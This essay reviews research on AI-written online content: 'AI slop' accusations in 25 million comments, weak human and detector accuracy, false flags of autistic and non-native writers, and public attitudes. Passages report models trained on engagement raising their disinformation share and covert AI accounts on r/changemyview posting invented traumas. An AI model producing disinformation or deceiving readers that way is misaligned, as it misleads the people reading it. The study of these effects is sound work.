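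Training a model to win attention can also change what it writes. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write competing social media posts about news articles. Another model, playing 20 different readers, chose a post from each pair, and El and Zou trained the first two models on the winning posts. In the more elaborate version of the training, they also learned to predict the readers' comments.

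After that training, Qwen's posts beat those of its untrained version 57.5% of the time, and the share containing disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%, which is the paper's headline increase of 188.6%. But competing for attention does not always make a model less truthful. Llama's posts also won slightly more often after the same training, while their share of disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53%.

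El and Zou tested election messages in the same way, and the results were more consistent and closer to ragebait. Populist rhetoric, such as a reference to "the radical progressive left's assault on our constitution", rose from 26.7% to 29.9% of Qwen's messages and from 23.0% to 25.0% of Llama's. The increases were modest, and simulated readers chose the winning messages. El and Zou tested only product descriptions on real people, so the experiment does not show that angrier political posts would win more human attention.

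There is also some evidence from a social network whose users are all AI agents. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) found that the 9,813 accounts that had shared at least one toxic post received somewhat more engagement than the others, by about 0.2 standard deviations. Toxicity may not be the reason, since accounts that post more often have more chances both to attract attention and to post something toxic.

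## Accusations of AI writing in 25 million comments

In *That's AI Slop, You Bot!*, Miklian and Katsos (2026) searched 25 million comments for replies claiming that a machine had written someone's comment. The comments were posted from January 2023 to May 2026 on 18 subreddits and Hacker News, a site where programmers and other technology workers discuss links. Accusers increasingly used insulting labels, nearly always "AI slop". But the accused comments looked no more machine-written than comments nobody had accused, by the measures that tell AI text from human text.

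Miklian and Katsos conclude that people now make these accusations mainly to police who belongs in a conversation, and that the accusations do not distinguish AI writing from human writing. There is good evidence that the language changed, but the evidence that accusers cannot recognise AI writing is weaker than it looks.

### How the researchers found accusations

Miklian and Katsos searched 25 million comments for accusations of AI writing, using 137 search patterns arranged in five tiers. Each pattern picks out every comment with a certain wording, such as "ChatGPT wrote this" or "AI slop". Grouping the patterns lets researchers measure what share of the matches use one kind of wording, such as insulting labels.

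A comment that matches a pattern is not necessarily an accusation. Someone who writes "my boss keeps sending us AI slop" is not accusing anyone in the thread, and someone who writes "people keep telling me ChatGPT wrote this" is complaining about being accused.

For *You are a Bot!*, Assenmacher, Fröhling and Wagner (2023) collected about 22 million English Twitter replies from 2007 to 2022 that contained the word "bot". They labelled 2,000 by hand and trained a model on them, which identified 9 million replies, about 40% of the total, as accusations. Before 2017, the yearly share averaged only 17.4%. The same word can evidently become more likely to be an accusation over time, which distorts any trend based on raw matches.

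Miklian and Katsos therefore had an AI model judge a sample of 7,500 candidates. There is some reason to trust a model with this job. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) used one to find Amazon reviews whose writers suspected that AI had written the book, then scored 50 of the reviews without seeing the model's answers. Dibia and the model agreed on 49. Of the 38 reviews the model flagged in the whole collection, two turned out on closer reading to make no such accusation.

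Models can also err consistently in one direction. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) reports that when models were used to detect toxic comments, their false positives correlated with the number of words such as "you", even when the models were also given the comment being answered. Accusations usually address someone too, so a model might mislabel an innocent reply as an accusation. The check is probably good enough to detect large changes, but less reliable for exact percentages.

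### What rose more than tenfold

On both platforms, the share of candidate accusations that used a pejorative label rose more than tenfold. This is the study's headline figure, and it does not measure the number of accusations per comment.

A search of a hypothetical forum finds 1,000 candidate accusations in 2023. Ten call the writing slop or something equally rude, and the rest say things like "this reads like ChatGPT". In 2026 the forum has the same number of comments and again 1,000 candidates, but 120 are rude. The pejorative share has risen twelvefold, from 1% to 12%, although members accuse each other as often as before. Accusations may well have become more common on the real forums, but the tenfold figure does not show whether they have.

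Nearly all of the increase in pejorative mentions comes from the spread of the word "slop", which now makes up 94% of them. In the imaginary forum, "slop" would account for 11.3 of the 12 percentage points in 2026, leaving 0.7 points for all other insults combined. Those insults would have started at nearly 1%, since hardly anyone was calling AI text slop in early 2023, so they would have become rarer. They would also have become rarer with any other overall rise of less than about seventeenfold.

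Some of that is fashion. *An Endless Stream of AI Slop* (2026) notes that Merriam-Webster made "slop", in the sense of low-quality AI content, its word of the year for 2025. A person who would have written "obviously ChatGPT" in 2023 may write "AI slop" in 2026 with no more contempt than before. Still, "ChatGPT wrote this" is in form a statement about where a text came from, while calling it "slop" also condemns it, so the accusations have become more insulting, at least on the surface.

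The word "slop" also covers many kinds of content. *Defective, Amplified, Contested* (2026) applies it to a one-minute soap opera about humanlike cats that had 186.5 million views. Software developers on Reddit and Hacker News use it for code that looks competent but takes much less effort to produce than to review. A contributor can submit such code in good faith. On Hacker News especially, a complaint about AI slop may be about a program or a linked article, not about who wrote the comment above it.

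As a placebo, Miklian and Katsos also tracked terms for fakery that predate 2022, such as "shill", for someone secretly paid to praise a product, and "astroturf", for a campaign that pretends to have popular support. A general rise in suspicion should have made these terms more common too, but they showed no such rise.

The comparison makes it unlikely that the growing use of "AI slop" just reflects a broader rise in distrust. But it doesn't show whether readers became less tolerant of AI writing or saw more of it. If chatbots wrote a growing share of the comments, complaints about AI would increase while complaints about shills stayed level, even if readers were as tolerant as in 2023.

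### From mockery to gatekeeping

Miklian and Katsos also coded 300 confirmed accusations as speech acts, classifying each remark by what it does in the conversation. To use invented examples, "Lovely essay, ChatGPT" mocks the writer. "Nobody here wants to read this, write it yourself or leave" is gatekeeping, because it tells the writer what they must do to be accepted. "Every forum I used to like is drowning in this stuff" is a protest about a general problem and has little to do with the person who posted the comment. Over the period, mockery gave way to gatekeeping and to this more general protest, which the researchers call structural.

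Three hundred accusations over 41 months is about 88 a year. If half of one year's accusations were mockery, the margin of error on that share would be around ten percentage points, and wider for each platform separately. A sample of this size would show a big shift, but small differences between years could be due to chance.

Gatekeeping can also be a way of enforcing a forum's rules. Hacker News banned AI comments in March 2026, so an accuser there in the last months of the study might have been pointing out a breach. People who try to keep someone out of a forum for using AI may also be right that the person used it. Coding 300 accusations by purpose doesn't show whether they were accurate.

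The more modest claim that people use these accusations to dismiss each other has better support. Bot accusations on Twitter rose steeply after 2017, and Assenmacher and colleagues concluded that users mostly called someone a bot to deny that they were human. They also describe Halperin's earlier study of 525 Facebook comments from the run-up to Israel's 2019 election, in which partisans used "bot" to belittle people on the right. However, in an experiment by Wischnewski and colleagues, Twitter users in general were no more likely to think an account was a bot because it disagreed with them politically. More experienced users were, perhaps because they had learned to use the word as an insult.

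Younger readers recognise the same use of AI accusations. For *Contextuality and Contradictions*, Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) collected 74 surveys from school and university students in Vermont. The students read an exchange about ghosting (cutting off contact without explanation). Person A says it is never acceptable, Person B replies that some situations are more complicated, and Person A answers "this feels very chatgpt".

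When asked why Person A said that, many students pointed to B's dashes or to B's failure to take a side. Others thought A did not want to hear the objection, and one wrote that the remark "shuts down the ability to bring genuine concerns up". The students were interpreting an exchange they had been given, so their answers cannot show how often real accusers have this motive. But a remark that some bystanders see as an attempt to silence someone can have that effect whatever the accuser meant. Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, had already made a harsher version of this point about office and academic work, calling the phrase in his title a classist slur.

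### The test of who gets accused

The claim that accusations do not detect AI depends on a matched comparison. Miklian and Katsos compared 421 accused comments with 2,048 that nobody had accused, scoring all of them on six measures of language. Some of these measures separate AI text from human text on average, so if accusers were responding to machine-like prose, the accused comments should have scored as more machine-like, but they did not.

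Miklian and Katsos describe this as a finding about which human text gets accused, but nobody knows who wrote the 421 comments. Some of them, and some of the 2,048, may have been written with a chatbot.

The sample is modest, but a simple comparison of averages would usually detect a difference of about 0.15 standard deviations, which is small by most standards. Wrong accusations are a harder problem, because they dilute the effect of right ones. Suppose AI comments score half a standard deviation higher than human ones on some measure, accusers are right one time in five, and a machine wrote one in fifty of the other comments. The accusers would be right ten times as often as people who accused at random. Yet the accused comments would score only 0.09 standard deviations higher on average, because their share of AI comments would be only 18 percentage points higher. A comparison of this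 size would miss that difference more than half the time.

If accusers were right four times out of five, the difference would be 0.39 standard deviations, and the test would almost certainly have found it. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that accusers are mostly right, at least about AI comments that have the usual features. It doesn't settle whether accusers can't detect AI at all or have some ability to detect it but are still wrong most of the time. That distinction may not matter much to the person accused, but the claim that accusations have nothing to do with detecting AI depends on it.

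The test also covered only comments. In 404 Media's *LinkedIn and X Are Flooded With AI Spam, Browsing Data Suggests*, the detection company Pangram reports that Reddit posts are far more likely to be AI-generated than the comments below them. A random accusation against a post is therefore more likely to be right than one against a comment. Someone who makes accusations about long, invented stories of family quarrels could be right quite often without being any better at spotting AI writing.

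### What six measures can miss

Readers may notice things about a comment that no general measure of language captures. Morgenstern and colleagues compared the students' answers with the reasons that editors of the English Wikipedia gave when they marked articles as AI-generated. The editors made 11,882 such marks between October 2024 and September 2026 and gave a reason for about half of them. The students thought AI writing was neutral, unemotional and short of opinions, whereas the editors complained that it was promotional and too enthusiastic.

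Both complaints make sense in their settings. A friend who answers a personal message with a balanced summary seems not to care, and an encyclopedia article that gushes about its subject breaks the encyclopedia's most basic convention. On this account, people suspect AI when a text does not suit its setting. The same students often described AI text as "too" or "overly" something, which implies that they had a standard for how much is normal.

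Pooling forums could hide a real pattern in the matched comparison. For example, enthusiasm might draw accusations in a forum for technical questions, while a lack of it draws them in a forum for personal troubles. In the combined data, enthusiasm would then appear to make no difference, even though readers in both forums reacted to it strongly. Those readers may still be wrong about who used AI, since people can write unsuitable prose without it. Morgenstern and colleagues make no claim about how often the editors or students were right.

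Readers may also notice clues outside the text, such as an account that posts six long answers in four minutes, or gives its age as 19 one week and 45 the next. Dibia found that seven of the 36 book reviews that actually made an accusation relied on signs of how the book was produced, such as botched AI pictures in a colouring book or an author who did not seem to exist. Measures of prose style would miss all seven. Another seven reviews gave no evidence, and most of the rest cited the style or shallowness of the writing.

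Two of the accusations Dibia found are certainly false, because the books came out in 2018 and 2019, before ChatGPT. One reviewer wrote that the book "read like copied from ChatGPT". The reviewer may have meant only that it was formulaic, which fits Miklian and Katsos's view that the accusation is no longer tied to whether a machine wrote the text. But these two are a small minority, and Dibia also found books that several reviewers independently accused, citing concrete evidence. Reviewers of a whole book also have more evidence to judge from than people reading a forty-word comment in a thread.

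On Wikipedia, the reasons editors give for calling a text AI-written have become shorter and more alike. Editors typically named about five features of the text early in 2026 but only two by August. The share of reasons that mentioned any feature fell from roughly 80% in December 2025 to under 20% in September 2026. Most reasons now consist only of a link to a guide to the signs of AI writing or, since July, to a noticeboard where editors coordinate the clean-up.

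The guide seems to standardise what people write. When the amount of text doubles, the number of different words grows by about 36% in reasons that cite the guide and about 52% in reasons that don't. Three very active editors placed 70% of the marks, but the same shift appears about two months later among everyone else.

Someone who posts only a link, like someone who posts only "AI slop", doesn't tell the writer what is wrong with the text. But a link to a noticeboard may lead to a case that several editors have already examined.

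### Why readers rely on bad signs

Miklian and Katsos explain the accusations with signalling theory, an idea from economics about how people judge qualities they cannot see. Before chatbots, for example, a heating engineer could spend fifteen minutes writing a clear four-paragraph answer to a forum member whose boiler kept losing pressure. Somebody who knew nothing about boilers would have needed an afternoon of reading to write one as good, and few people would have bothered. Readers who could not judge the advice could therefore take good prose as a fair sign that the writer had made an effort and probably knew something.

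Clear writing was a useful sign of knowledge because it took the ignorant much more effort than the knowledgeable. A chatbot can now produce four clear paragraphs for either of them in seconds, so readers learn very little from how well an answer is written. Miklian and Katsos write that this breaks "the old promise to readers that good writing meant real thinking".

Other writers have reached much the same diagnosis. So and Long (2026), in *The social and cultural life of artificial intelligence (AI) slop*, define slop as a condition in which the signs people usually use to judge quality and credibility have stopped working, not as a particular kind of content. Narayanan, in *AI removes frictions that organizations used to rely on*, lists forum posts and blog comments among 50 things that used to take enough effort to limit their numbers. An essay published by the technology company O'Reilly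 argues that when credible-looking work becomes easy to produce, people tend to invent new barriers to help them decide what deserves attention.

A reader of the boiler thread still has to decide whom to believe, and may start to look for other signs of AI writing, such as dashes, tidy paragraphs and an absence of spelling mistakes. The word "delve" is a well-known sign. According to *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026), it has become a convenient marker of AI-sounding English, and its frequency nearly tripled as AI writing tools spread. Even if AI caused that entire increase, people would have written about a third of the current uses anyway. A reader who treats every "delve" as proof would accuse many innocent people, especially where the word is part of ordinary formal English.

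Publicizing such signs makes them less reliable. A free tool called Humanizer removes the features listed in Wikipedia's guide from a text. Morgenstern and colleagues report that it had more than 63,400 stars, a rough measure of popularity, on the code-sharing site GitHub by November 2026. Someone who wants to pass off a chatbot's answer as their own can run it through the tool. The engineer, who has nothing to hide and may never have heard of the guide, keeps using dashes. If enough people disguise their AI text while honest writers don't change how they write, readers who look for dashes could end up suspecting the honest writers instead.

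Readers keep using such poor signs partly because accusers hardly ever find out whether they were right. An accusation takes a few seconds to type, other members may upvote it, and the accused person usually cannot prove that they wrote their own comment. Miklian and Katsos conclude that substitute signs can spread even when they are inaccurate, as long as ordinary readers have no way to tell whether text is AI-generated. How well readers can recognise AI text is disputed, and some people who use chatbots heavily are much better at it than most.

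The signalling argument fits the results, but the study does not test it directly. Its data begin in January 2023, after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether readers previously took fluent comments as a sign of effort. The study also cannot easily separate readers who can no longer rely on that sign from readers who object to AI on principle, perhaps because of its effects on jobs or artists. Both might write "AI slop" under the same comment. The growth of structural protest suggests that some accusers object on principle.

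Miklian and Katsos also argue that better detectors would not end the accusations, since their purpose is increasingly social. This is plausible for people who use the word to get rid of an opponent. It is less convincing for the reader with the broken boiler, who would probably welcome a reliable test.

Artists have found better ways than forum users to show that their work is their own. *But Can You Draw It Live?* (2026) describes communities for commissioning digital art, where artists suspected of using AI have drawn on a livestream, shared their layered files or posted videos of their work in progress. Drawing live is still much harder for someone who cannot draw, so it is evidence of skill, as good prose used to be. These communities also use weaker signs, such as whether a picture matches the artist's earlier style, which can make it risky for an artist to try something new. Forum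 comments have no equivalent of the livestream. Filming yourself typing forty words takes more trouble than the comment is worth, and you could be copying them from a chatbot on another screen.

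## People wrongly taken for machines

Jenny Campbell answered a serious question about mental health on Reddit with about three paragraphs. She has an informal background in the subject, so she followed the pattern she had learned, opening and closing with an affirmation. Soon afterwards someone replied that AI had written her comment. WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot* found that Campbell had defended herself against such accusations roughly a dozen times in five months, and that some of them turned into harassment.

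Campbell is deaf, and as a child she came to depend on writing because she struggled to express herself in other ways. She still posts in subreddits about subjects such as consciousness and Jungian psychology, but she has stopped using em dashes and now deliberately adds mistakes to her comments, which she calls "painful". Her accusers seldom gave reasons. WHYY relies on her word that she wrote the comments herself, and she has no stronger evidence to offer her accusers.

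### How well readers recognise AI text

Most people are only slightly better than chance at telling real Reddit conversations from AI-generated ones. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) took real Reddit conversations and had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B write artificial ones under the same posts, matching the number and length of the comments. Participants saw the two versions side by side and picked the one they thought was human. The 203 who passed the attention checks were right 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They were right more often when the artificial conversation came from GPT-4o (66%) than from Llama (56%), and longer conversations were not reliably easier to judge.

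A forum reader has a harder task, because they have no human version of a suspicious comment to compare it with. The models were also given only a very simple instruction to behave like Reddit users. Someone who put in more effort, or used a newer model, could probably fool more people.

The researchers also asked participants how they had recognised the AI comments, and analysed the answers of the 58 who got at least 80% right. Nearly half mentioned tone, such as a lack of sarcasm or humour. Some said the AI comments were longer, although the models had instructions to match the human word counts. But each participant judged only about six pairs. If all 203 had had the same 61% chance of being right on every pair, about 50 of them would have scored that well by luck. The 58 may not have been especially good at the task, so the signs they listed are weak evidence of how to recognise AI comments.

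An earlier experiment had an even worse result. Radivojevic, Chou and colleagues (2024), in *Human Perception of LLM-generated Text Content in Social Media Environments*, showed 1,095 people two discussion threads each and asked them to mark the replies written by bots. Participants were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than chance. The human replies may have sounded artificial because they came from volunteers acting out assigned personas.

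*Is it Cake or is it AI?* (Ramos, 2026) reviewed 30 studies from 2025 and 2026 and found that only two of 24 results for text were clearly above chance. This probably somewhat understates readers' ability, because Ramos based the margins of error on the number of people in each study, regardless of how many texts they judged. In one study, two raters of application essays identified the AI-generated ones with 97% and 99% accuracy, but with only two raters, this does not count as clearly above chance under Ramos's method.

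Knowing the subject does not seem to help either. In *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities*, Shulman, Kitkowska and Warner (2026) tested people on advice about diabetes and back pain. Neither personal experience of the condition nor training in recognising AI text made a detectable difference.

Regular use of chatbots may help much more. *Beyond Detection* (2026) describes an experiment in which five people who often used language models for writing judged 300 non-fiction articles, and their majority verdict was wrong only once. They did well even when paraphrasing or special instructions had disguised the AI text. The articles gave them far more evidence than a forum comment would, and a majority vote cancels out many individual mistakes. Still, the result shows some people can recognise AI writing very well, so an accuser is not necessarily guessing.

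### Dashes, lists and good grammar

The em dash, a long dash that can replace commas or brackets, is probably the best-known supposed sign of AI writing. *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026), a study of its growing use in medical preprints, points out that most keyboards have no key for it. A person often needs extra effort to type one, while a model produces it as easily as a comma.

Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, had twelve models write essays on everyday topics and counted their em dashes. Some of the results, with a human comparison:

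| Writer | Em dashes per 1,000 words |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 |
| Eight published human essays (average) | 3.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 |

The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so one essayist used dashes more often than any of the models. At these rates, a 100-word comment by GPT-4.1 would contain about one dash. GPT-5.4 would use one in about every seven comments of that length, and the average essayist one in every three. A dash is therefore some evidence that a comment came from GPT-4.1 rather than a person, but if the alternative is GPT-5.4, it slightly suggests a human author. Forum users probably type fewer dashes than published essayists, so a dash may be a slightly better sign of machine authorship on Reddit than these figures suggest. Freeburg measured these rates in February and March 2026, and newer models may differ.

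Lists and bold headings are even easier to remove. When Freeburg told the models to write plain prose without formatting, all twelve almost stopped using them, and Claude Opus 4.6 also dropped to 0.19 dashes per 1,000 words. Formatting can expose people who carelessly paste a chatbot's answer, but it also leads to false accusations against people who write their own. The person who started *Ask HN*, a Hacker News thread about such accusations, writes long answers full of lists and adds emoji out of a habit picked up from documentation software, and someone had mistaken one of those answers for AI.

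The words that chatbots overuse also quickly become outdated as signs of machine authorship. Alex Reinhart, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University, told WHYY that in his team's comparison ChatGPT had used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as people did. He has since found that some of the patterns he identified have shrunk or vanished in newer versions.

Grammar is the most confusing sign, because readers treat both good and bad grammar as evidence of AI authorship. More than 90% of the students surveyed by Morgenstern and colleagues believed they could at least sometimes recognize AI writing. Some looked for mistakes and others for a lack of mistakes, and one student described AI writing as both extremely formal in its grammar and full of grammatical errors. Dibia noticed a similar conflict between experienced chatbot users, who in an earlier experiment had associated AI with nearly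 perfect grammar, and some Amazon reviewers, who accused books of being AI-generated because the grammar or editing was poor.

Campbell's deliberate mistakes may therefore do her little good. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges compared texts by writers who had been warned about AI detection with texts by writers who had not. They picked the warned writer's text as the human one 54% of the time. The warning was meant to make people edit more carefully to sound human, and if it did, the benefit was small.

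### Why a good reader can still be wrong most of the time

A reader might flag 70% of AI-written comments and only 10% of human ones. If AI wrote 2% of a forum's comments, then 1,000 comments would include 20 by AI and 980 by people. The reader would flag 14 of the AI comments and 98 of the human ones, so only 14 of the 112 flagged comments, or 12.5%, would be AI-written.

If AI wrote 30% of the comments, the same reader would flag 210 of the 300 AI comments and 70 of the 700 human ones. AI would then have written 75% of the flagged comments, although the reader would be no better at spotting them. If AI wrote 13%, Pangram's figure for longer Reddit posts, about half of the flagged comments would be AI-written.

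These assumed figures are generous. Bouleimen and colleagues measured a 61% success rate. Under the usual statistical model of paired choices, a reader with that rate who wrongly flagged 10% of human comments would catch only about 19% of AI comments. About 4% of the comments that reader flagged in the first forum would be AI-generated, compared with 45% in the second. Frequent wrong guesses would also fit Miklian and Katsos's finding that accused comments looked no more machine-written than others.

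Most people who suspect a comment is machine-written say nothing, but accusations can still add up when many people read it. Suppose one in a hundred readers who wrongly suspect a human comment posts an accusation. With the 10% error rate above, each reader then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of accusing the writer. Someone who posts 25 comments a month, each seen by 100 people, would receive about twelve accusations in five months. That is roughly Campbell's total, so a writer could reach it without having an unusual style.

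### Who gets flagged most

Errors are probably not spread evenly, though, because some people's ordinary writing has more of the features that readers and detectors look for. Most of the evidence is about detectors. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* reports that a detector flagged only four more posts per thousand in autism forums than in other subreddits. Posts in the autism forums tended to be shorter, and the detector flagged short posts more often, so the researchers repeated the test on posts cut to exactly 300 words. The detector still flagged more of the posts from autism forums, 1.7% compared with 1.2% of the others.

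The study used a single detector, which OpenAI released in 2019 to recognise text from GPT-2, a much older model than those behind ChatGPT. It also inferred that people were autistic from the forum they posted in. Some of these forums let non-autistic people post, and many autistic people post elsewhere on Reddit. The researchers argue that this mixing probably hides part of the real difference. That is plausible, but the two sets of forums also discuss different topics, which could itself produce a difference. The usual explanation for false positives is that the writing is predictable, but the autism-forum posts were no more predictable than the others.

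*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes tests in which AI detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English-exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but made almost no mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. When the researchers used ChatGPT to improve the vocabulary in the non-native speakers' essays, the detectors flagged far fewer of them.

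Newer evidence shows that the false-positive rate depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that second-language writers had sent to an editing company between 2018 and 2022. They treated the manuscripts as human-written because they dated from before ChatGPT was in wide use. One detector flagged none of them and another flagged all. Fast-DetectGPT, which La Cava and colleagues had used on Reddit with a strict threshold, flagged 25%.

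After the company's native-speaking editors revised the manuscripts, Fast-DetectGPT's false positive rate rose to 32%, while that of another detector, MAGE, fell from 17% to 8%. Sounding more like a native speaker therefore does not reliably protect writers from being mistaken for machines. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it cannot show that second-language writers are misidentified more often. One author also works for the editing company.

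Park and colleagues used what appears to be the same GPT-2 detector as the autism study. It flagged 93% of the manuscripts, compared with under 2% of the Reddit posts. Unless the two teams set it up differently, the type of writing affects the flag rate far more than whether a post came from an autism forum, which made only a small difference.

There is less evidence about whom human readers accuse. After one *Ask HN* contributor published a conversation with a non-native speaker, a Reddit user was convinced that the mangled sentences came from AI. A book reviewer quoted by Dibia suggested that a badly written guide might be AI slop, poorly edited, or the work of an author whose first language was not English. In a 2023 survey mentioned in *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, 10% of American teenagers reported being falsely accused of using AI for schoolwork, and Black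 teenagers reported this twice as often as white and Latino teenagers. These examples don't show how often forum readers accuse particular groups, or how often those accusations are wrong.

### One accuser or several

The Amazon reviewers who accused books from 2018 and 2019 of being AI-written were certainly wrong, but most suspicions about books cannot be settled. Dibia collected 863 critical reviews of 78 bestsellers early in 2026, and an AI model flagged 38 of the reviews (4.4%) as suspecting AI authorship. The share was 35% for books about generative AI and below 6% in each of the seven other categories.

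The subject of a book seems to affect how readers explain its faults. Among reviewers who complained strongly about shallow content, 13% also blamed AI when the book was in an AI category, compared with 4.4% when it was in gardening, history or self-help. A book about ChatGPT may prompt readers to suspect AI. It may also be more likely to contain text written by ChatGPT, especially if the author published it without an editor, and the study cannot separate these explanations.

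Dibia distinguishes isolated suspicion, where one reviewer uses "AI-generated" to mean something like "formulaic", from repeated suspicion, where several reviewers accuse the same book and cite evidence. Eight books drew at least two accusations, and reviewers of four of them also cited concrete signs such as botched pictures.

Agreement between accusers is stronger evidence if they judge separately and do not share the same mistaken ideas. But Amazon reviewers can read each other's reviews before writing their own. Campbell's accusers may also have all reacted to the same careful style. If they did, a dozen accusations are hardly better evidence than one. Dibia suggests that bookshops give weight to repeated accusations only when they come with concrete evidence. This would have protected most of the authors in the study from a stray remark.

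The accusations did not seem to hurt the authors much. Accused books had about the same sales rank as the others, and the most accused one averaged 4.1 stars even though half of its critical reviewers in the sample suspected AI. But the study included only bestsellers, so it would have missed any book that suspicion had kept from becoming one.

### What suspicion does to trust

Readers who know that some comments are machine-written, but not which ones, may trust all of them a little less. In *PEERPEN*, Kim, Gong and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drafts or improves replies to people in distress, and interviewed 15 people who tried it on a copy of Reddit's interface. Some expected that if such tools became common, people seeking help would begin to doubt replies written without them. The researchers call this "authorship spillover". One participant thought someone in crisis might feel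 worse after discovering that a reply was AI-written than if nobody had answered.

These are predictions from a small group, and Kim and colleagues did not measure trust in a real forum. But an earlier experiment described by Shulman and colleagues supports the general idea. People reading profiles on an online marketplace distrusted those they believed to be AI-generated, but only when AI-generated and human-written profiles appeared together. Most forums now contain both kinds of writing. Suspicion can also make reading less pleasant. Radivojevic and colleagues found that participants felt less comfortable with posts they thought bots had written. Since the participants were so often wrong, people must have written some of those posts.

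Dibia cites 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants, in which people trusted work less after learning that AI had helped with it, whether or not they had already suspected this. Writers therefore have a reason to hide even minor use, such as having a chatbot correct a few sentences. As more of them hide it, suspecting everyone else becomes more reasonable.

People who write without AI may start to censor themselves. While preparing their paper, Morgenstern and colleagues became wary of every em dash and list of three, and they worry that people will feel comfortable using a narrower range of words. Campbell has stayed in forums but now writes worse than she can. It is not known whether false accusations drive many people out of forums altogether.

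### When suspicion protects readers

Some readers would have been better off being more suspicious. For example, a doubtful member of r/changemyview might at least have given less weight to the invented traumas in the covert AI accounts' comments.

A warning can also improve people's judgement. Ramos reports a study of 21 women who chatted with either a person or an AI. Those who knew beforehand that their partner might be a chatbot identified it correctly 85% of the time, compared with 52% for those who did not. The study was tiny, and people in a live chat can test their partner with questions, which readers of old comments cannot do. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that people miss signs they could notice if they were looking.

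Readers can act on a suspicion without accusing anyone. A reader who doubts some medical advice can check it against a better source, and one who doubts a dramatic personal story can look at the account's other posts or not rely on the story. Neither response harms an honest writer. Sympathy is harder to handle this way, because Kim and colleagues' participants valued a kind reply largely as a sign that somebody had made the effort to write it.

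Even an open accusation can turn out well when the two people can talk. One engineer in *Ask HN* said a colleague had accused them of using AI during a code review. The engineer objected, the two discussed it, and they now have a clearer understanding of when to disclose AI use. Campbell's accusers were strangers, and by her account the first had not read her comment.

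## What the public thinks of AI-made material

People who accuse others of posting AI-written material are a small part of any forum's readers, so their comments are a poor guide to what everyone else thinks. Surveys in several countries suggest that most people want to know whether AI made what they are looking at, and that few want it to write their news. But when researchers show people the same text with different labels, an AI label can change their response much less than the surveys imply.

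### Wanting to know, and being able to tell

*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults, conducted from 9 to 15 June 2025. In it, 76% said it was extremely or very important for people to be able to tell whether pictures, videos and text were made by AI or by a person, and only 6% said it mattered little or not at all. Someone could consider this important without wanting a label on every post, for example because they would prefer platforms to filter out AI material.

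In South Korea, the polling company Open Survey questioned 900 people who had used YouTube, Instagram or TikTok in the previous month, according to 진 (2026), in *AI면 AI라고 밝혀라"⋯SNS 이용자 10명 중 8명 '표시 요구'*. Of these, 85.6% thought AI-made content on social media needed a label, and 54.1% called labels essential. For adverts and reviews, 37.8% wanted to know which part the AI had made.

In Pew's survey, 12% of people were extremely or very confident that they could tell AI material from human material, 35% were somewhat confident, and 53% had little or no confidence. Verasight's *Most Americans feel able to spot AI-generated content* reports that 57% of the 1,509 American adults it surveyed a few weeks later were at least somewhat confident, compared with 47% in Pew's survey. The two headlines seem to conflict mostly because they group the answers differently.

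In November 2025, soon after the food-stamp videos, the same company asked 1,000 adults how confident they were that they could recognise AI videos. Verasight's *Seven-in-ten Americans feel confident spotting AI-generated videos* reports that 71% were confident. Three of the five possible answers counted as confident, so this doesn't show that confidence had risen. Teenagers seem more confident than adults. Fortune (2026) reports that about a third of American teenagers were highly confident they could tell AI content from human content, compared with about two in ten adults.

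People who feel confident that they can spot AI-generated videos may still be bad at it. Participants in Xue and colleagues' experiment often misjudged which videos were AI-generated. In an October 2026 poll, 43% of American voters said that AI adverts had fooled them during the campaign (Rafferty, 2026, *43% of voters say they’ve been fooled by AI ads this campaign*). The real share may be higher, because voters can count only the fakes they later found out about, or lower, because some may have wrongly decided that a genuine advert was AI.

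### Comfort depends on the use

Pew also asked the same 5,023 people to imagine learning, after the fact, that AI had been involved in something. In one case they imagined seeing a painting they really liked and later finding out that AI had made it. They then said whether they would like it more, like it less or feel the same. Pew Research Center's *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react* gives the answers for seven such cases:

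| What people imagined learning | More negative | No change |
|---|---|---|
| A candidate used AI to help write a speech they liked | 71% | 25% |
| AI would decide whether they got a loan | 57% | 35% |
| AI wrote a news article they found informative | 56% | 36% |
| AI made a painting they liked | 49% | 48% |
| AI recommended a doctor's promising treatment | 45% | 41% |
| They had been talking to a customer service chatbot | 41% | 53% |
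| AI made a song they liked | 38% | 58% |

More people objected to the speech than to the song, perhaps because voters expect a speech to reflect what the candidate thinks. But candidates have long used human speechwriters, so the objection can't simply be that someone else wrote the words.

Young adults were much harsher than older adults about AI-made art. Among those under 30, 66% would like the painting less, compared with 36% of people aged 65 and over. For the song, the figures were 53% and 26%. In the same survey, a third of the younger group said they interacted with AI at least several times a day, compared with 19% of the older group, so lack of experience with AI does not explain the difference.

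For news, the age difference is reversed. The Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025), from a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, found that younger people tended to be more comfortable with AI-driven news. The polling company YouGov ran the online survey from 5 June to 15 July 2025 in Argentina, Denmark, France, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On average, 12% of people were very or somewhat comfortable with news made entirely by AI, compared with 21% for AI with some human oversight, 43% for a human journalist with some help from AI, and 62% for news made entirely by a human.

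Respondents' comfort also depended on what journalists used AI for. Over half were comfortable with using it to correct spelling and grammar (55%) or to translate (53%), but only 26% were comfortable with using it to create a realistic image when no photograph was available, and 19% with an artificial presenter or author.

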